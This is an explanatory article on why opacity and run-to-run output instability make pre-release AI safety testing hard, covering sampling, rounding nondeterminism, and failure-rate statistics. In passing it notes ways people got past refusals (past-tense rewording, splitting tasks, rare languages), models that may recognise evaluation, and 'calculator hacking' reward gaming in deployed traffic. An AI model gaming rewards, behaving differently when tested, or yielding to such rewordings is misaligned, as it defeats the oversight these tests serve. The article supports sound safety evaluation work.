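# Opacity and unstable outputs as obstacles to assessing AI safety before deployment

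## What a safety assessment before release has to establish

In a pre-deployment safety assessment, a developer or someone outside the company uses tests and argument to judge, before release, whether an AI model's risks are acceptable. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety tests of its new models, and governments have begun to take part in assessments. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess what the model could do. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety.

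Testers usually have days or weeks to examine a language model before release. After release, millions of people use it for purposes that no tester thought of. It is hard to infer from tests how the model will behave in use, because nobody can fully explain how its internal computation produces its outputs, and those outputs can change from run to run and with small changes of wording in the prompt.

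Suppose an assessor asks a model for a nerve agent recipe, and the model refuses. To conclude that it will also refuse next week, when another user words the request differently, the assessor needs some reason to think that the refusal wasn't particular to that one run.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a request arrives, software cuts it into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms them by arithmetic that uses the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that the developer set by training. The list that the network computes at one layer while processing one token is an activation. After the last layer the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities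 for the next token:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Suppose that only two tokens can follow the request for the recipe. One starts a refusal, the other starts a helpful answer, and the refusal token scores four points higher. The helpful token then has a probability of about 0.03% at temperature 0.5, 1.8% at temperature 1, and 12% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the program always picks the top-scoring token, although small numerical differences in the hardware can still change which token that is. Real vocabularies are far larger, and an answer that starts out helpful can turn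 into a refusal a sentence later, so these numbers don't estimate how often a real model fails. But the example shows how a model can refuse an assessor's request and later help someone else who sends the same prompt, even though its weights haven't changed.

Many current models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The program samples this text token by token, like the rest of the output, and the answer depends on it, so an early difference in the reasoning can change the answer.

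The scores come from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, a model learns from examples, whereas ordinary software follows hand-written instructions. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of text and then adjust it, largely by rewarding outputs that human raters approve of. Refusals come mostly from this later stage, and no programmer writes a line of code that blocks, for example, requests about nerve agents. Training makes refusal more probable on the examples it covers, and the developer hopes that the effect spreads to other requests. Sometimes it doesn't, and Bengio and colleagues note that a prompt in a language that was rare in the training data can get past the safeguards.

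### What the assessor is asking

An assessor may want to know what a model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities), or whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to defeat them. The refused recipe provides much more evidence on some of these questions than on others.

Evaluators can learn almost nothing about a model's capability from a refusal, because the model may refuse whether or not it could have produced what was asked for. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators get round this by querying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse, and switching off the filters that screen requests and answers. Evaluators who can test only the product on sale may conclude that the model lacks a capability when its safeguards are blocking it.

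The most reassuring finding would be that a model cannot produce a dangerous recipe, since it would then be safe on this count however anyone asked. This is very hard to establish. Performance depends heavily on the test examples and the prompt, so a failed attempt may only mean that the tester asked badly. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The case for releasing such a model rests on its refusals and filters, so it becomes pressing to know whether they will still work next week.

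Propensity concerns whether the model refuses an ordinary user who asks plainly, while safeguards concern whether it still refuses someone determined. People have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense or by splitting a task into harmless-looking steps. Safeguards also include parts of the product outside the model. When a test request fails, a separate filter may have blocked an answer the model had already written, and an assessor who sees only the screen may be unable to tell.

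An assessor's access to a model determines what they can see. In black-box testing, they see only its inputs and outputs. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's weights, activations or gradients (numbers that show how a small change in each weight would shift the output). Charnock and colleagues describe "grey-box" access as falling in between, where an evaluator might see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Even that would help in the nerve agent case, because the assessor in the two-token example would see a 1.8% chance of a helpful opening, while a black-box tester would see only one refusal.

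*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals as "highly limited" and at the developer's discretion. Outsiders also have little time. The research organisation Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

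Opacity is the lack of a reliable, human-understandable account of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs. Even developers, who hold every weight and can record every activation, lack such an account, so giving an assessor full access would not solve the problem. Opacity is therefore different from the restricted access in black-box testing, although people also call the models themselves "black boxes". Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. One reason is that models spread information across many neurons, the small processing units that make up a layer, and a single neuron can help represent several unrelated things. Interpretability methods, which try to explain these workings, need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

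### From one refusal to next week

The assessor has now recorded one refusal, or perhaps a thousand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to behaviour under conditions that the test did not include. The inference requires enough trials to tell a real difference from noise, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and success that extends beyond the particular prompts tested. These requirements correspond fairly well to the parts of the question about the nerve agent. "Next week" means another random draw, "another user" means an input from a different population, and "in other words" means a prompt that the assessor never tried.

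Finding no harm in testing puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless something links the distribution of test inputs to the distribution of deployment inputs. Suppose a model does harm only on a certain set of inputs, and this set is almost absent from the test distribution but makes up most of the deployment distribution. The assessor can draw thousands of test prompts and see no harm, while the released model does harm in most of its use.

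The case is deliberately extreme, but test prompts do differ from real user queries in practice. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users, and attackers may well write prompts closer to those in the tests.

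In older kinds of engineering, predictions about how a system will behave in use often rest on an explanation of how it works. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will carry next week's traffic can inspect the drawings, look up the strength of the steel, calculate the load at which a girder would give way, and then check the calculation with a load test. Conventional programs are similar. If a pharmacy's ordering software rejects any dose above a fixed limit, an auditor can find the line that enforces the limit, see that it applies to every customer, and predict without running the program that it will reject an order above the limit next week. Large programs have bugs, and hardly anyone reads all of their code, but when one fails, an engineer can usually trace the failure to particular lines.

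An assessor needs either regular behaviour or an explanation of how the system produces its outputs. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because its effects were regular enough to extrapolate from one group of patients to the next. A card-shuffling program gives a different order every time, but its programmer can still work out the odds from the code.

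Output instability is change in a language model's output between runs of the same input, or between inputs that differ in ways that should not matter. It makes past behaviour a less reliable guide to future behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report both forms, and mention that irrelevant information in a maths problem can sharply lower accuracy. An older case comes from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude 2, which Kaur examines. Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts for harmful answers. On one of the four, the model failed in only about half of its responses, so a tester who drew a single response would have had a roughly even chance of recording a success.

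An assessor can measure random failures if they occur at a steady rate. If a model provides the recipe in one run out of fifty, enough runs will reveal it, and the assessor can report a failure rate, meaning the probability that a model shows a specified unwanted behaviour on a run drawn from a stated set of inputs and settings. Assessment is harder when the rate changes with the wording, the language or the earlier conversation, because the assessor then has to know which changes matter. For the pharmacy software, the assessor can find this out by reading the code. A language model's weights are too opaque for that, so the assessor has to try one variation after another.

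### The gap between tests and use

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to describe how performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Part of the gap comes from poor tests, since models may have seen the questions during training or may find shortcuts to the right answer in a multiple-choice format. Better questions would help with these problems but would not catch everything. In one experiment their report describes, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

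According to the report, mature safety-critical industries often hold their systems to quantified reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) similarly quotes Bengio, speaking in July 2026 as co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel, as saying that AI capabilities are outpacing scientific understanding.

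Test results may be a less reliable guide to a deployed model's behaviour if the model can recognise when it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses "evaluability" to mean the trust that pre-release results will generalise to the deployed model, and warns that this trust may break down if the model is sufficiently aware of evaluation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers evidence from before December 2025, and there has been progress since. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the model awaiting release write the next reply. An automated grader counted the bad replies, and after release they ran the same count on real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations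 from four releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time, and its estimated rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

This does narrow the gap, but with some exceptions. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the estimate, and most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the live one. Averaged over all 20 categories, the simulation also did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

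The method relies on next month's conversations resembling last month's, so it suits common behaviour in ordinary use. But requests for nerve agents are presumably rare in a sample of past conversations, and attacks that use wording invented after release won't appear in it at all. Williams and colleagues themselves regard deliberate stress tests as still crucial for rare, severe cases.

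## Why one prompt can produce different answers

Much of the variation between runs of the same prompt is deliberate, because the serving software (the program that runs the model and returns its text) uses random-looking numbers to sample each token. A formula computes these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers.

An assessor can therefore keep the randomness and still repeat a run. SGLang, an open-source serving program, accepts a seed with each request. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), its developers describe the method. The software uses the seed to compute a noise value for every token in the vocabulary, adds the noise to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total:

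next token = the i that maximises z(i) / T + g(i), with g(i) = −ln(−ln u(i))

As before, z(i) is the token's score and T is the temperature, and u(i) is a number between 0 and 1 that the software derives from the seed. This rule gives each token the same probability as ordinary sampling does. An assessor could run a prompt with a thousand seeds, find that the model gave the nerve agent recipe under seed 613, and run seed 613 again to study what happened.

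The replay works only if the scores are the same both times, and on an ordinary server they often aren't. *CoRun* (2026), a paper on serving software, points out that the same prompt can produce different text even when the user fixes both the seed and the sampling settings.

### Rounding and the order of addition

At temperature zero, a model does not choose tokens at random, but the same prompt and weights can still produce different text, partly because of how computers add numbers.

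A computer keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in the format that most programming languages use by default. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an AI company's article from September 2025, illustrates the consequence with two sums:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first sum, the computer adds 0.1 to 1e20 but can't store the extra digit, so it rounds the result back to 1e20. Subtracting 1e20 then gives zero. In the second sum, the two huge numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. The sums are mathematically equal, but the computer's result depends on the order of the steps. In another demonstration, the company took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

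Language models usually run in low-precision number formats, which save memory and time. A common one, BF16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, and the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, and then 1, gives an exact total of 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, which keeps about seven digits, both orders give the same answer.

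### How other people's requests change an answer

A server usually gathers waiting requests into a batch and processes them together, so batches are larger when more people are using the service. The server's graphics processors (GPUs) have many cores, and each layer of the model requires them to add up long lists of numbers. With a large batch, there are enough sums to keep every core busy, so one core can compute each sum in full. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then adds up the partial totals.

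A server might add 1,000 numbers in one pass when it is busy and in four groups of 250 when it is quiet. The change in the order of addition changes the rounding. These small differences pass through the model's remaining layers and affect the scores of the candidate tokens. Usually the text stays the same, because the top token is well ahead. But if two tokens are almost tied, the differences can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from a different text, and the two answers diverge.

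Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at one such point. In one run the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Under the sampling formula, the first pair corresponds to a score gap of about 0.125, which is one rounding step in BF16 for numbers between 16 and 32. In the two-token example of the nerve agent request, the refusal led by four points, and rounding is very unlikely to close a gap of that size. But a model that reasons before it answers may write thousands of tokens, and a near-tie anywhere in them can send it towards a different answer.

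Engineers call a calculation batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. The standard software for running language models doesn't have this property. Other people's messages affect the answer only by changing the order in which the software adds numbers, and their contents don't leak into it.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the way a GPU schedules its parallel work, a common explanation among engineers. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation because a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time. It attributes the variation to the server's load, which no single user controls, and says a server that received exactly the same set of requests would produce exactly the same outputs. That seems right for most servers but not all. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a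 paper on how models store earlier text, reports that a rerun on the same machine matched the first run at only 30% of positions. It traces the mismatch to one routine in Nvidia's software, and reruns matched completely with that routine switched off. An assessor with a private server should check that its outputs are repeatable before relying on it.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, with each answer running to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

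The company then rewrote the routines that do the additions so that they always split a sum in the same places. A sum of 1,000 numbers, for example, always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, a job that took 26 seconds with the original routines took 55 with the new ones, or 42 after some optimisation.

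### How much it matters for a test result

Some differences between a model's answers don't affect safety, such as whether it gives Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" or "New York City". The effect of differing answers on test scores is a better guide to how much they matter, and that effect varies a lot.

Yuan and colleagues report the largest effects in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025). They ran four small models at temperature zero under 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. With BF16 precision on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. The accuracy figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem.

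The 9% is a standard deviation (9.15 percentage points), so it understates the gap between the highest and lowest of the twelve scores, which must be at least 17 points. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can move the score a lot. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. A similar-sized model that doesn't write long reasoning stayed below two points even on AIME'24. The 9,000 tokens are also a standard deviation, calculated for each problem across the 12 set-ups and then averaged. In FP32, both kinds of variation on AIME'24 nearly disappeared, but FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs.

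In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 1,319 school-level maths problems at three levels of traffic, again at temperature zero, and changed nothing else. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. This is fairly reassuring for an assessor counting failures over many prompts, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out, but less so for someone trying to reproduce one alarming transcript. Neither study measured refusals, which can also change between runs.

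Averaging over repeated runs also helps. When Yuan and colleagues sampled the small reasoning model at temperature 0.7 and averaged 16 runs of each AIME'24 problem, the standard deviation across six set-ups was 1.7 points, compared with 0.4 for 64 runs. They recommend sampling many times and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 if running the model only once at temperature zero.

### What serving software offers in 2026

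The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, can now switch the effect off, although neither does so by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still describes the feature as a beta and lists supported Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips and several dozen tested models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's deterministic mode also covers sampling with a seed. In the developers' own test of Qwen3-8B, 50 trials in normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

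Few services would turn these modes on, mainly because they are slow. In 2025 LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Xin and colleagues measured larger slowdowns on multi-GPU servers. Each token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's mode as in normal operation, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's, though some of the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers with a growing queue. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast routines but stops the software from choosing among them according to the batch, and it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal operation.

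At least one developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has built in batch invariance from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant routines for both training and serving, with overhead the company calls minimal. Reproducible serving therefore needn't be slow, but it takes a good deal of engineering.

Even a batch-invariant server gives repeatable outputs only on the same hardware configuration. Splitting a model over four GPUs instead of two changes the order of addition again, and different types of chip can round differently. Researchers have started to address both problems. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents routines that give identical results regardless of how many GPUs the model is split over, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) does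 the same for different types of chip.

Customers of the commercial services have less control than they used to. OpenAI offered a seed, on a best-effort basis, and a "system fingerprint" that showed when the set-up behind the model had changed. Its reference page for developers, *Create chat completion*, now labels both "deprecated". They never guaranteed identical outputs, and Microsoft told its customers that some variability was "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint matched. Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which return an error if the user sets any temperature other than the default, so an outside assessor cannot test them at temperature zero.

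### A reproducible copy or the live service

An assessor with access to the weights can load them on a private server, turn on deterministic mode and fix the seeds. The assessor can then reproduce every failure. They can also change one sentence of the prompt and know that any change in the answer came from that sentence, and a second assessor with the same set-up can check every token of the result.

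But users never interact with this copy. If the assessor also sets the temperature to zero, the test can miss failures that users will see. In the two-token example, the helpful opening can appear at temperature 1 but never at temperature zero. The assessor can solve this particular problem by running many seeds at the temperature that users get.

Faults in the live service can also change a model's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces weeks of complaints in August and September 2025 to three bugs in the company's infrastructure. InfoQ (2025) reports that one of them sent requests to the wrong servers and, at the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another came from a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and interfered with the choice of tokens. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed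 between them. These bugs made answers worse and weren't obviously dangerous, but a test on one private server that was working properly would have missed all three.

The live service is what people use, but it can change during a test, and a failure may never recur. Before release, its final form doesn't exist yet, so the assessor must rely on the developer's description of it. Differences of this kind probably explain OpenAI's poor forecast of calculator hacking.

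Where time allows, it makes sense to test both the configuration that the developer plans to release and a deterministic copy of it. The assessor can measure how often failures occur on the planned configuration, investigate them on the deterministic copy, and repeat part of the test on the live service after launch. If there is time for only one, the planned configuration is the better choice, because that is the system the developer is deciding whether to release.

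### What to record

A test result describes a whole system, of which the weights are one part. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for people who train models, recommends fixing the software environment, the seeds and the arrangement of GPUs, and logging the full configuration. For a safety assessment, the record needs at least the following:

- Weights: the exact version, with a checksum of the files if the assessor has them. A product name can stay the same while the model behind it changes.
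- Precision: the number format of both the stored weights and the calculations. Some 8-bit formats choose their rounding scale from the whole batch, and Xin and colleagues warn that this alone can make an answer depend on other people's requests.
- Hardware: the type and number of chips, and how the software divides the model among them.
- Serving software: the version, the batch size, and whether deterministic mode was on. Any separate filters belong here too. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs with a biology filter as well as a cybersecurity one, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*.
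- System prompt: the full text of the instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's message, along with the version of the product around the model. In the spring of 2026 users complained that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in products such as its coding tool. Customers who reached the model directly noticed nothing, since that service hadn't changed.
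- Sampling settings: temperature, seed, length limit and, for reasoning models, the level of effort. "Default" is not an adequate entry. A request that doesn't mention effort runs at "high" on Claude Opus 5 and at "medium" on Opus 5.5. Non-default settings can also have side effects: Anthropic now adds a hidden watermark to text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but may leave it out when the user changes the temperature.
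- Tools: which ones the model could use, in which versions, and with what permissions. On October 7, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company restricted the web-fetching tool in its managed agent service to addresses that had already appeared in the session. The same agent could reach fewer pages the next day.

The record should also include the date and time of every run and the complete output, since the assessor may not be able to reproduce it. Outsiders who test a commercial service don't know the precision, the chips or the batch size, and should record these as unknown unless the developer supplies them.

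## Estimating how often a model fails

Once an assessor has fixed and recorded the configuration, the simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run a prompt many times, count the failures and divide by the number of runs. A single run provides very little information. If a prompt makes the model fail 20% of the time, one test passes with probability 80%, and ten tests in a row all pass with probability 0.8^10, or 10.7%. For n independent runs and a failure rate p,

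P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the two-token example, the helpful opening had a probability of 1.8%. Ten runs would include it at least once 17% of the time, and a hundred runs 84% of the time.

The true failure rate usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an estimated rate p from n runs. After 20 failures in 100 runs, the true rate is probably between 12% and 28%. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many runs.

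### How often refusals change

In *The Instability of Safety* (first version December 2025, revised October 2026), Larsen (2026) measured how much refusals vary. The study used 876 harmful prompts from two public test sets and four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

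On average, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 runs, from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3. Many of the changes were between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, 17.8% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance, compared with 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals.

Mixing four temperatures also raised the figure. With the temperature fixed, an average of 7.8% of prompts changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Rounding differences in the serving software probably cause some of the changes at temperature 0, and the grader causes others. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the prompts at temperature 0, yet the grader gave mixed labels on nine of those prompts. A second grader agreed with Claude on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. When Larsen kept only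 the responses they agreed on, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, although this filter may also have removed some real variation.

The unstable prompts clustered in a few subjects. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. The overall average therefore depends a good deal on how many copyright requests the test set contains, and it isn't a good guide to requests for nerve agents. More variation also did not mean more compliance. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the models wrote less coherently at that setting.

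Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, and ten or more for decisions about deployment. Larsen bases this advice on how often a small sample gives the same majority label as all 20 runs. For Llama, one run matched the majority 92.5% of the time and three runs 95.1%. But the majority label is the wrong measure for many safety questions. If a model complies in nine of 20 runs, its majority label can still be "refuse", and a determined user can ask again. Larsen saw at least one full compliance in 454 combinations of prompt and model, about 13% of the total. Among these, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two.

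The study tested small models on direct requests, without the tricks people use to get past safeguards. It shows that refusals can vary a lot between runs, but its percentages may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026.

### Stress-testing a prompt

Electronics engineers expose components to heat and high voltage so that hidden faults appear sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts this idea to language models by repeating prompts many times and raising the sampling temperature. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), describes the same method and the same four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B). The first paper reports about 90 prompts in its main comparison and the companion reports about 225,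 all from a public benchmark of risky requests.

In a preliminary test of one model, Gemma failed on 5.5% of runs at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In the main comparison, each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark. It then answered the same prompts 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

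In the three-run test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989. In the 100-run test at the same temperature, Gemma failed on 19.5% of runs and GPT-OSS on 7.8%. Broadwater also recalculated the failure rates under narrower definitions of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content, or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
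| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma fails about 2.5, 4 or 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on how failure is defined. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, which is a defect but rarely dangerous. Gemma's were mostly answers that hedged or changed the subject without clearly refusing. An assessor who reports a failure rate also needs to report the definition used.

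Deeper sampling can't fully explain the contrast between the benchmark scores and the failure rates, though Broadwater presents it as the cause. Three runs per prompt give a noisier average than 100, but at the same temperature the expected average is the same. Applying the benchmark's scoring to the labels from the 100-run test gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below the reported scores, so something besides the number of runs must have differed. In the companion paper's three-run test, the four models already failed on 14.4% of runs overall, and the worst of them failed on 31.9%.

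Running each prompt more times reduces the margin of error and improves the chance of finding prompts that fail only occasionally. Broadwater found that estimates for most prompts settled after 20 to 50 runs. The cost was low, at least for short answers. Broadwater estimates that running and grading 225 prompts cost $0.06 per model for three runs each and $0.95 for 50.

A failure rate also gives a rough forecast for deployment:

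expected failures = number of requests × failure rate

By the broadest definition, 100,000 requests like the test prompts would produce about 19,500 failures from Gemma and 7,800 from GPT-OSS. The same number of ordinary requests should produce far fewer, because ordinary users mostly ask for harmless things.

### When no test fails

Often an assessor sees no failures at all. The estimated rate is then zero, but the true rate may be higher, and the assessor needs to know how much higher it could plausibly be. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

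(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n independent test runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. A service that receives ten million requests a day could therefore fail 10,000 times a day and still have had about a 5% chance of passing the test. The true rate could also be zero, and 3,000 clean runs can't distinguish the two. Lowering the bound to one expected failure a day would take 30 million clean runs.

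A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the grader misses one failure in five, the bound when no failures are recorded rises to 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n.

In a large study of simulated ChatGPT deployments, Williams and colleagues predicted before checking the results that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, which they treated as the detectable limit. The rule of three gives this bound when about 100,000 conversations show no such behaviour. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur about 300 times in ten million requests.

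The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant and that test requests resemble those of real users. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within a single deployment than between one model and the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of this.

### Runs that share a prompt

The 3,000 runs in the example must also be independent. Suppose that an assessor writes 100 prompts and runs each one 30 times. If a model refuses a prompt 29 times, it will probably refuse the thirtieth time as well, so the last run adds little. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size:

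effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. ρ is 0 if all prompts have the same failure rate and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 194. The upper bound is then 3/194, or about 1.5%, which is 15 times the previous bound. At ten million requests a day, this corresponds to up to about 150,000 failures a day.

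The 1.5% bound assumes that most prompts never fail and a few bad ones fail half the time. Thirty runs would almost certainly expose a bad prompt, so the assessor has in effect checked 100 prompts and found none bad. By the rule of three, up to 3% of all prompts could still be bad, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. The bound depends on how failure rates are distributed across prompts. A smoother distribution with the same correlation (a beta distribution) gives about 0.75%, which is still much weaker than 0.1%.

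An assessor can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so they have to borrow a value from similar tests or try several. Existing results suggest that failures cluster. In Broadwater's three-run test, 14.4% of runs failed. If every combination of model and prompt had failed at that rate, about 63% would have passed all three runs, but 81.7% did.

If results from repeated runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, repeating 100 prompts can never raise the effective sample size above 200, while 3,000 different prompts run once each could count as 3,000. An assessor who wants to put an upper bound on the overall failure rate should therefore use most of the budget for new prompts. Repeated runs are better for finding out whether a particular prompt fails intermittently. Prompts generated from the same template may also fail together, in which case the effective sample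 size of 3,000 different prompts is below 3,000.

### Measuring rare answers without waiting for them

Access to token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 runs, an assessor who samples 500 answers will see no harmful ones 95% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sample from an unsafe model, which gives harmful answers often, and use token probabilities to correct for the difference between the models. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely as the target model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With this technique, called importance sampling, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

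The correction requires the probability that each model assigns to each answer, which a black-box tester usually can't see. The unsafe model must also produce the kinds of harmful answer that the target model would give. If the target fails in a way that the unsafe model almost never does, a sample of 500 will probably miss that failure.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Importance sampling helps with a prompt that the assessor already has. In deployment, users will send millions of prompts that nobody tested, and a few may be much riskier than any in the test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to predict how risky the worst of these prompts will be.

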